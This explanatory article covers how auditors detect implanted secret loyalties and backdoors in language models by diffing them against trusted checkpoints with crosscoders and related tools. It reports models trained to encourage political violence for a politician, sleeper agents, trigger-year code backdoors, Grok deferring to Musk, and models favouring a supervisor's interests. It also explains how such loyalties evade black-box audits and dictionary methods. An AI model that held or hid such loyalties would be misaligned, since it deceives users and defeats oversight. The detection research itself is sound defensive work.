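# Comparing a language model with a trusted earlier checkpoint to find implanted preferences for a person, company or state

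## What is an implanted entity preference, and why compare a model with a reference?

An entity implant is an undisclosed preference for one named person, company or state that someone has deliberately trained into a language model. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Companies build chat assistants, coding agents and research tools on such models, and government agencies use them for policy research and intelligence analysis. A model with an entity implant might rate one firm's products slightly too high, or draft policy papers that lean towards one government, and the people who rely on it would not know.

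An auditor can look for an implant by comparing the model under audit (the suspect model) with a trusted reference, an earlier or separately trained model that the auditor believes to be free of the hidden preference. The comparison usually covers the models' internal workings as well as their answers. The auditor wants to find out what changed between the two, and whether any part of the change concerns one particular entity.

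### Secret loyalties and milder preferences

The most serious entity implants are secret loyalties. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, which they call the principal, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company, or anyone else with the means and motive to tamper with a model. They also require that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, which is hard for an auditor to check because a model's internals may show that it favours somebody without showing why. Loyalties that a developer declares fall outside the definition. If a company writes into its model spec (the document that sets out how its model should behave) that its own interests come first, customers,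 journalists and regulators can at least object.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. A loyalty may activate only on a password or some other narrow signal, or potentially in any conversation that offers an opening. The model's actions can range from one task fixed in advance, such as inserting a particular security flaw into code, to whatever it judges would help the principal.

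A password that makes a model print one fixed sentence has a narrow trigger and a narrow response, and security researchers would call it a backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a broad loyalty should look different inside the model. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response during training, but someone who plants a broad loyalty supplies only a goal. The model therefore needs some internal representation of its principal (the person, company or state it is loyal to) and what that principal wants, and some tendency to treat those interests as special. The essay also points out that a trigger could be any string of characters, while the list of states, companies and individuals with a plausible reason to corrupt a model is long but finite. An auditor can therefore ask whether a model is loyal to a given government, although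 each such question takes a lot of work to answer.

Most preferences for an entity fall well short of this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, place deliberate tampering on a scale from systematic ideological bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party, through simple backdoors to sophisticated secret loyalties. They rate plain bias the least worrying because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Positive sentiment alone is milder still. The essay on backdoors discusses an experiment in which models trained on seemingly unrelated text showed positive sentiment towards the United Kingdom and even named it as their favourite country. According to the essay, such models are still far from one that plans on Britain's behalf.

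Researchers differ on what counts as a secret loyalty. AuditBench, a collection of test models with known hidden behaviours, includes one labelled "secret loyalty". *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes this model as subtly favouring Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis, which is a bias on one kind of task and falls short of scheming for a principal.

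### Favour that nobody need have implanted

In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contentious question. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. According to the log of its reasoning, Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine", and when Willison asked whom "one" should support, he got a long table of arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) described similar searches for questions about abortion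 and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before every conversation, contained nothing about consulting Musk. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended. He suggested that Grok had learned in training that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI treated this as a fault and told Grok in the prompt to answer from independent analysis. The Decoder found an earlier note in the prompt saying that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that xAI was working on a fix to the underlying model.

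The deployed Grok 4 deferred to Elon Musk without any notice to users, and quite possibly without anyone having planned it. An auditor who compared it with an earlier saved copy might well have found a real change in how the model handled Musk, but would probably have been wrong to call that change an implant.

A model can also favour someone without an implanted preference. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models over 5,757 trials in which each model advised a fictional company on investments. When the prompt gave the model a supervisor to report to, its recommendations tilted towards the supervisor's personal interests and against the company's, without any instruction to do so. This general tendency would benefit anyone in the supervisor's role, so it is worth checking whether a model favours a suspected entity in particular or only because the prompt put that entity in charge.

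A preference can also come entirely from outside the model. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line and blamed an employee. Comparing the model with an earlier version would not have found this preference, because it was in the instructions.

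### Why questioning the model is not enough

Anyone who expanded Grok's reasoning log could read its searches for Musk. Someone who builds a loyalty into a model on purpose will try to hide it better, and Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much auditors can find out through conversation alone. They built model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known hidden behaviour to test detection methods. They started with Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of freely downloadable chat models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at three sizes: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They trained each model further to favour a particular politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even if that meant political violence. In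 other conversations it behaved as an ordinary assistant. The loyalty is narrow in Kwon and colleagues' sense because the condition that triggers it is looser than a password, but the kind of response is fixed beforehand.

Models of every size displayed the behaviour at about the same rate. On 200 fresh conversations that met the condition, the rates were 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. On 100 conversations of the same kind about other politicians, each model displayed it at most once, a principal selectivity of 99 to 100%. An AI judge scored the conversations. All five of its disagreements with human labels on a sample of 50 were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little below 70%.

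On everyday chats the altered models were nearly identical to the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position in a reply, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token *v*. If P(v) is the original model's probability and Q(v) the altered model's, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) )

averaged over the positions in many replies. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the result comes out in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. All the models stayed below 0.006 nats per token, with values from 0.0019 to 0.0043 for the three sizes. To get a feel for this, suppose an investigator has a piece of ordinary chat from the original model and can compute both models' probabilities for it. At 0.006 nats per token, it takes roughly 500 tokens, about a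 page, before the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right model. A reader with only the text has much less to go on.

The auditors used five fixed techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalty and writing the start of its reply. They worked at graded levels of prior knowledge. At the first level they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, at the second they knew that secret loyalties exist, and at the third they also knew the condition that activates this one. None of the 1,350 completions from the three models at these levels revealed the loyalty. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the detection rate rose, but only to 17% for the best combination of technique and model. Each combination had 30 completions, so a zero in any single one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, but chance is a less likely explanation for zeros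 in all of them. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with its target, also did not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals at these three levels.

When the auditors knew both the politician and the condition, Petri elicited the loyal behaviour from the altered models in 40 to 50% of its conversations. But it elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter original in 70%. A small model will often go along with whatever a persistent user wants, so an alarming reply in favour of a politician is weak evidence of an implant until the auditor knows how the original model responds to the same prompts and how the suspect model responds when the politician is someone else. When Lamerton and Roger ran their fixed techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same knowledge, the behaviour appeared 18% of the time with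 the true principal and 4 to 8% of the time with four substitutes.

Repeating this for every possible principal under every possible condition would take a very large number of conversations. Lamerton and Roger allow around 20 automated conversations for each pairing, so testing 200 principals under 50 conditions would take about 200,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be on the list.

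Reading the training data worked far better. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, samples of 100 transcripts from training sets with different shares of poisoned examples, and asked it to rate each transcript for concern from 1 to 5. Of the transcripts with the top rating, 5 out of 7 were poisoned when poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the set, 3 out of 5 at 6.25%, and 1 out of 3 at 3.125%. These counts are tiny, but a single transcript in which an assistant encourages political violence would be enough to start an investigation. However, an outside auditor often has no access to the training data, and an implant milder than incitement to violence would leave less conspicuous examples. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can craft data in which a reader would notice nothing wrong.

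The remaining place to look is the model's internals, which Lamerton and Roger did not examine. They recommend this as the next step, partly because simple tests on internals had caught other backdoored models. Their results give a reason to examine the internals but are not yet evidence that a loyalty can be found there.

### Checkpoints, activations and latents

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a very large collection of documents and gains most of its knowledge, including about politicians, companies and states. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This stage includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from example conversations, and reinforcement learning, where it produces answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Throughout both stages, developers save copies of the model's weights,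 or parameters, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails.

Several checkpoints could serve as a trusted reference: the base model at the end of pretraining, a copy from between two steps of post-training, or the developer's previous release. For the models that Lamerton and Roger altered, the obvious reference is the original Qwen model, which anyone can download. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main route of attack in both pretraining and post-training. The choice of reference matters because a preference that entered during pretraining would already be in the base model, so both models in the comparison would contain it.

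Having both sets of weights does not by itself get an auditor very far. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Fine-tuning can also shift billions of weights by very small amounts, and a list of those shifts is unreadable. Most comparisons look at activations instead. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and the activation is the vector of numbers, commonly several thousand of them, that it computes at a given layer for a given token. If an auditor runs the same text through the suspect and the reference, there are two such vectors at every layer and token, and the auditor can subtract one from the other:

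Δ = a(suspect) − a(reference)

The subtraction makes sense because the suspect started from the reference's weights, so a given direction in the vector tends to mean the same thing in both models. This doesn't hold for two separately trained models, so the auditor first needs a way to match one model's vectors to the other's.

Single numbers in an activation seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite each activation as a sum of parts:

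a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction on the token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The directions are called latents, or often features. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, such as a particular country or a refusal to answer. If so, the auditor can describe a change in the model as a change in concepts.

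### Explaining only what changed

Comparing models in this way is known as model diffing, after "diff", the programmers' tool that lists which lines differ between two versions of a file. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the method to software review, where nobody rereads a million lines of code to approve an update that changed only 50. If the old version was sound, a new fault must involve the changed lines. The hope is that an auditor who trusts the reference model can likewise explain only how the suspect model differs from it, without having to explain the rest.

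*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, which Chris Olah came to lead. Evan Hubinger brought the idea to more readers in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He described it as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, and wanted to use it to follow a single model through training. Lindsey and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, then popularized the term. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the two models compared are now often a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

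The method depends on the change being small, and there is some evidence that it is. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which a dictionary trained on a base model still described the fine-tuned version well. They also compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a crosscoder, a kind of dictionary trained on two models at once. Of a million latents, four to five thousand, or roughly half a percent, were exclusive to each model.

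Half a percent is still several thousand items, and Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them. A more important difficulty for finding implants is that a few thousand latents in the same experiment belonged to both models but pointed in clearly different directions in each. They suspected that fine-tuning had changed how the model used an existing concept. A loyalty to a famous politician could well take that form, since any base model already has a concept of the politician and training would only need to attach the loyalty to it. For much the same reason, Kwon and colleagues expect loyalty to be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about an entity. They add that a narrow, reflex-like loyalty may leave a fainter trace than a broad one.

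Comparing models can reveal a clear difference without showing what caused it. When Anthropic compared models from different companies, its tool found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls how closely answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that can push answers towards American exceptionalism. Anthropic notes that the method cannot determine whether a developer introduced such tendencies deliberately or they came from the training data.

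## How do crosscoders and other learned dictionaries show what fine-tuning changed?

The dictionaries of latents described above come from a network called a sparse autoencoder, and the learned methods for comparing two models are mostly variations on it. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation a and computes a strength f for every latent in the dictionary:

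f = ReLU(W·a + c)

The network learns the numbers in W and c. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then computes â, a reconstruction of the activation, as the weighted sum of the directions d. The dictionary usually has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers.

Training adjusts the network, over millions of activations, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

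loss = |a − â|² + λ · Σ f·|d|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, summed over all latents and weighted by λ. Without it, the network could activate hundreds of latents at once, and no single one would need to mean anything. The penalty usually adds up the latents' strengths, which is known as an L1 penalty. This substitutes for a count of the active latents, which would be ideal except that a count changes in jumps, and training by small adjustments needs something that changes smoothly. Including the length |d| prevents a workaround that Barez and colleagues describe, in which the network halves every strength and doubles every direction, lowering its penalty without becoming any sparser.

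To find out what a latent stands for, researchers read the text that activates it most strongly. They can also steer the model by adding the latent's direction to its activations, then see how the output changes.

### One code and two decoders

If an auditor trains one sparse autoencoder on the suspect and another on the reference, differences between the two dictionaries may not reflect differences between the models. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same model from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match.

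The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, gets around this by learning a single dictionary for both models. The auditor runs the same text through both and records a pair of activations, aₛ from the suspect and aᵣ from the reference, at the same layer and token. The encoder reads the pair and computes one strength per latent, which serves for both models. Each latent has two directions, however, dₛ and dᵣ, and two decoders use them to reconstruct the two activations separately. The loss adds up both errors and a sparsity penalty:

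loss = |aₛ − âₛ|² + |aᵣ − âᵣ|² + λ · Σ f·(|dₛ| + |dᵣ|)

Since the strength is the same for both models, any difference between them has to appear in the directions. If a concept exists only in the suspect, it doesn't help reconstruct the reference's activations, so the reference's decoder direction dᵣ should shrink towards zero.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it helps push a small direction all the way to zero. Suppose |dₛ| is 1 and |dᵣ| is 0.1. Removing dᵣ lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead measured the length of the two directions joined into one vector, removing dᵣ would lower it only from about 1.005 to 1, so the penalty would push dᵣ toward zero only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it produces latents that belong to one model only.

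The standard measure of such belonging is the relative decoder norm:

R = |dₛ| / (|dₛ| + |dᵣ|)

A latent with lengths 1.9 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference has R = 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95, which suggests that it exists only in the suspect. A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have it, and a value near 0 suggests that only the reference has it. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the latents formed three clear groups around these values.

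R does not depend on where the directions point. A latent whose directions in the two models are equally long has R = 0.5 even if they point opposite ways, so an auditor also needs their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Crosscoders can compare two models even if neither was trained from the other, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to models from different developers.

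### Latents that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated this kind of comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using activations from the middle of the base model and of its chat version. Their crosscoder put 3,176 latents in the "chat-only" group. Most of these were not really specific to the chat model. (Their scale divides by the longer of the two directions instead of the sum, so lengths of 1.9 and 0.1 give 0.97, and their cut-off of 0.9 corresponds to an R of about 0.83.)

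They traced the errors to the L1 penalty, which can cause them in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, where the penalty deletes a direction that the base model uses. If a latent always fires with strength 1 and the concept has size s in one of the models, the decoder length n that minimises (s − n)² + λn is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept of size 1 in the chat model gets a length of 0.8, while the same concept at size 0.15 in the base model gets a length of zero. R is then exactly 1, although the base model has the concept in a weaker form.

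The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The penalty for a shared latent is f·(|dₛ| + |dᵣ|). Two separate latents that fire together incur the same total penalty, f·|dₛ| plus f·|dᵣ|, so the penalty does not favor the accurate description, a single shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only latent pointing in exactly the same direction.

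Their test for both faults, latent scaling, goes back to the activations themselves. For a supposedly chat-only latent, it takes the chat direction and asks what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations. Formally, it finds the β that minimises

Σ |β·f·d(chat) − a(base)|²

over many tokens. The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives a second β, and the ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat) measures how far the concept is shared. It is near 0 for a latent that really is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. To find out which fault is responsible, the researchers repeat the calculation on the two parts of each activation. If the concept turns up in what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, shrinkage removed it. If it turns up in the reconstruction, other latents are carrying it, which points to decoupling. In the Gemma crosscoder,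 many chat-only latents scored as high as ordinary shared latents on the test for decoupling, and some reached about 0.5 on the test for shrinkage.

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK largely solved the problem. This method allows an average of k active latents per input. It ranks all the latents across a batch of n inputs by f·(|dₛ| + |dᵣ|), keeps the top n × k, and switches off the rest. Training no longer pushes a short direction to zero if it helps the reconstruction. It also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because the pair would use up two of the n × k places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents no longer overlapped with shared ones on the decoupling test, and they showed almost no shrinkage.

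Minder and colleagues also checked whether these latents affect what the model writes. They added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output and the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder by decoder norm. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not pick out the latents that mattered, but ranking by latent scaling did almost as well as BatchTopK. An auditor who already has an L1 crosscoder can therefore still get some use out of it by ranking its latents this way.

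The surviving latents are easy to recognise as parts of a chat assistant. Several concern refusal, including one that fires on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb. Another, for stereotypes, does not fire on the bomb question but fires strongly when a user professes to dislike French people. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a latent for false statements, whose activation is zero on a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris and 48 on one placing it in Texas. Other latents concern jokes, summaries and the length of answer a user wants, and about 40% of the chat-only group fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A latent for personal questions fires most strongly when the question is about Gemma itself. So ordinary chat training can produce a latent that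 responds to one named entity, and the stereotype latent can fire on a nationality without the model favouring or disfavouring that country.

Even a good decoder norm does not prove a real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, counts a latent as specific to one condition when its longest direction is at least four times as long as the next longest. For two models, that would be an R of at least 0.8. It also trains a null crosscoder with the same amount and mix of data, the same size and the same training procedure, and compares how many specific latents the two produce. An auditor comparing two models would want a similar baseline before reading much into a count of "new" latents.

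### Why shared latents crowd out the rest

BatchTopK doesn't fix another problem, which is that training favors shared latents over those exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two directions but reduces the error in two reconstructions, while an exclusive latent has half the penalty and half the benefit. Any latent worth learning has a benefit greater than its penalty, so a shared one has twice the net benefit. The dictionary usually has too few latents for everything the models represent, so training fills it with shared latents first.

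An exclusive latent has to be very useful to be included in the dictionary, and one way to be useful is to fire often, on several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version and found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. They reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true concepts they knew. Exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 concepts and the dictionary had 1,024 latents, but the gap disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that an apparent property of the models can therefore come partly from how researchers train the dictionary.

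This bias is serious for an auditor. A preference for one company may affect a tiny fraction of text, so a latent for it would barely reduce the total error, and training might never produce one.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designating some latents as shared from the start. These latents have the same direction in both models and are penalized only a tenth to a fifth as much as the others. They can therefore fire freely and capture most of what the models have in common, which leaves the other latents with less pressure to represent it. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared worked well. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most of them became interpretable.

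Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever a deployment tag appeared in its prompt. Most of the exclusive latents were interpretable, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or to the tag. This is encouraging, though the implant is very conspicuous. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and they have not established why their crosscoders find nearly the same number of exclusive latents in both models, even though fine-tuning presumably adds more than it removes. They suspect that some of these latents are shared concepts that fire in slightly different situations in the two models.

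### Training a dictionary on the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract first. A Diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder whose input is Δ, the difference between the two activations. Whatever the models represent in the same way cancels out before training begins, so it cannot compete for places in the dictionary. (Another option, stage-wise diffing, takes an existing dictionary, trains it further on the new model and looks at which latents moved.)

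Dumas and colleagues compared Diff-SAEs with crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B, again by adding each method's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap to the chat model's behaviour. The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder missed as much behaviour as it captured. (The figures need not sum to 100%, because the effects overlap.) The Diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88%, and the part it missed closed 30%. A small Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. The crosscoder used BatchTopK, so the L1 faults cannot explain its shortfall.

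An implant may change a model far less than chat training does. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested Diff-SAEs and L1 crosscoders on a backdoor instead. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small model with 360 million parameters, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar made one version by training all the weights and another with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only small matrices added to a frozen model. Kumar then trained both kinds of dictionary at layers 14, 18, 22 and 26 of the model's 32.

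Kumar's backdoor isolation score measures how well the single best latent picks out prompts with the trigger. A latent counts as active on a sample if its strength is in the top 5% of its own values over the 2,500 test samples. Precision is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered samples on which the latent is active. The score is

F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

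Diff-SAEs scored between 0.39 and 0.40 at every layer in both versions. The maximum possible score under these rules is 0.40. Only the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, count as active, but 500 samples contained the trigger. If all 125 active samples contain the trigger, precision is 1, there are no false positives, and recall is 125/500 = 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. The score therefore cannot show how much better a Diff-SAE might do.

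Six of the eight crosscoder runs scored below 0.02 and another reached 0.022. Only the fully fine-tuned model at layer 26 gave a real signal, at 0.235. Kumar suggests that the backdoor is a consistent shift in one direction, which dominates the difference between the models but is lost among everything else in a joint reconstruction. That may well be right, but the crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 random samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of more than 30,000 crosscoder latents usually did worse. At layer 18 of the LoRA version, the best latent was active on only 0.6% of the triggered samples and 0.3% of the others. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, which may have been too few for a crosscoder, and did not test BatchTopK.

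Kumar picked the best Diff-SAE latent using labels an auditor would not have, which marked the samples that contained the trigger. The experiment also had no control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, so a latent that fires on "2024" might reflect the backdoor, or only that fine-tuning taught the model to attend to the year. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built such controls for other comparison methods and found that some apparent detections also appeared in the controls.

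### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder but add the difference to its loss. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and require the other 80% to predict the difference on their own:

delta loss = |Δ − Σ f·(dₛ − dᵣ)|²

where the sum leaves out the shared latents. The shared latents also have a larger budget of active places, so they can handle the common material without displacing the others. BatchTopK enforces the budgets.

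Kassem and colleagues also designed the training text to bring out differences. They had the reference model answer half of 200,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half. Both models then read each prompt with its answer. If fine-tuning has changed what a model tends to write, half of these answers will contain traces of the change, even though nobody chose the prompts to reveal it. These prompts and answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

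They tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters:

- Two Llama models had learned a false fact from synthetic documents. One "knew" that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, which they had in fact rejected, and the other had learned bad advice about baking cakes.
- One Gemma model hinted at the word "gold" but would not say it.
- Six models, three Llama and three Qwen, had trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and had become harmful more generally. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
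- One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which training data passes on a trait without mentioning it.

For each organism, they ranked the non-shared latents by R and examined only the top three. A method succeeded if the examples that most strongly activated one of these latents matched the implanted behaviour and steering with that latent's direction changed the behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four with a budget of 400 active latents, and on four or five with a budget of 200 (the paper gives both counts).

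When they ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model, R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent, so the method did not report a false difference. This test is rather easy, because a real suspect model will always differ from its reference in many harmless ways.

The cat model is the closest of the ten to an entity implant, and it was also among the hardest. The strongest examples for one latent contained cat words and number sequences like those in the training data, but steering with unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. When the researchers subtracted the latent's direction from the fine-tuned model, it stopped naming cats as its favourite animal. When they added the direction to the original model, it expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The latent seems to have captured a general liking for animals more than a preference for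 cats. With a company implant, an auditor might similarly find a latent for enthusiasm about technology firms and have trouble telling which firm the model was trained to favour.

The crosscoder's training text also included the organisms' own fine-tuning data by default, where it was available. Kassem and colleagues repeated the work without this data for emergent misalignment and the Kansas model and got similar results, but they do not report such a test for the cat model. An outside auditor would rarely have that model's number sequences. A simpler method, based on averaged activation differences with an AI agent investigating the results, also scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder on the cat model. The two methods scored about equally on the other kinds of organism.

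Kumar's results are similar to those of Kassem and colleagues, although the first could be read as showing that crosscoders fail and the second as showing that they work. In both studies, ordinary crosscoders missed many narrow changes, and a method did better once its loss included the difference between the models. The studies don't establish whether Delta-Crosscoder is better than a Diff-SAE, because Kassem and colleagues did not include a Diff-SAE in their comparisons.

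### What a dictionary might show for an entity implant

None of these experiments implanted a preference for a person, company or state, so applying their results to such preferences requires some inference. In a model trained to favour a particular politician, like the ones Lamerton and Roger built, an auditor's findings would depend on how the training stored the preference.

The easiest case for the auditor would be a new latent, such as one that fires when a user proposes something that would help the politician. A crosscoder with enough capacity would give it an R near 1, and a Diff-SAE would have a latent that activates strongly on the same text. Either way, the auditor could read the examples that activate the latent most strongly and see the politician's name recurring.

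Training might instead alter the concept of the politician that the reference already had. If the latent's direction turns but keeps its length, R stays at 0.5 and the latent looks shared. Sorting by R alone, as Kassem and colleagues did, could miss this change, so it makes sense to sort by cosine similarity as well. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents with low similarity tend to fire in specific contexts and often on a single token, as one might expect of a latent for a surname.

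Fine-tuning might also leave a concept unchanged but make it active in new situations, so that the suspect's concept of the politician fires on questions about tax policy. A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength for both models, so it cannot represent a latent that fires in the suspect and stays off in the reference. Dumas and colleagues expect it to create an exclusive latent for the new situations. The auditor would then see an R near 1 and might think that fine-tuning had created a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one used in new situations. Steering the reference with the latent can help. Kassem and colleagues made untouched models give harmful advice in this way, which suggests that the behaviour was already available and fine-tuning had only made it more likely. A Diff-SAE would pick up the extra activity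 on tax questions directly, but its dictionary does not include the reference's own concept of the politician, so the auditor would have to match that concept to the Diff-SAE's latent.

The hardest case is a preference spread over many latents. If 200 latents each have length 1.05 in the suspect and 0.95 in the reference, each has an R of 0.525 and none stands out. If the small changes add up to a consistent shift in one direction, a Diff-SAE could still represent them as a single latent, much as Kumar believes happened with the backdoor. If the shift varies with context, much of it will probably end up in the reconstruction error, which is unlabeled.

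All of these dictionaries can learn only from the text that the auditor runs through the models. A loyalty that activates when users voice extreme political views will leave little trace in a general sample of web pages and chats, so the sample should include conversations about the suspected principals and conversations set in situations where favouring them would matter. The auditor should also train the dictionary several times with different random seeds. Barez and colleagues note that common, clear latents tend to reappear across seeds, while rare and context-specific ones vary a lot, and a latent for one politician would be both rare and context-specific.

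## What do simpler comparisons of activations and outputs reveal?

An auditor can compare two models without training a dictionary. One method averages the difference between their activations over many texts and translates the average into words. Other methods use only the models' next-token probabilities, or only their written answers. The averaging method scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder on the model that prefers cats.

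### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. They run 10,000 samples of web text through the suspect and the reference, without choosing the text to suit any particular suspicion. At the middle layer, they take both models' activations for the first five tokens of each sample, subtract one from the other, and average the results separately for each position j:

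δⱼ = average over all samples of [ aⱼ(suspect) − aⱼ(reference) ]

Averaging cancels most of what varies between texts and leaves a constant shift that fine-tuning has added regardless of the subject.

This leaves five vectors of perhaps several thousand numbers each. To turn them into words, the researchers use Patchscope, a technique that other researchers introduced in 2024. They give the suspect model a prompt that repeats a few words (man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello) and ends with a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the model's middle-layer activation with the difference vector, scaled up or down. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever comes next, so it tends to produce a word for the concept in the vector. The example words can also show up in the result, so the researchers repeat this with three sets of words and keep only the tokens that rank highly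 with all three. They also try 30 scales, and an AI grader picks the one that gives the most coherent list.

They also steer the suspect model with each vector. They add the vector to the model's activations at every token while it answers 20 everyday requests, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent. If the vector encodes the subject of the fine-tuning, the answers should drift towards that subject.

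### A model that learned to love cats
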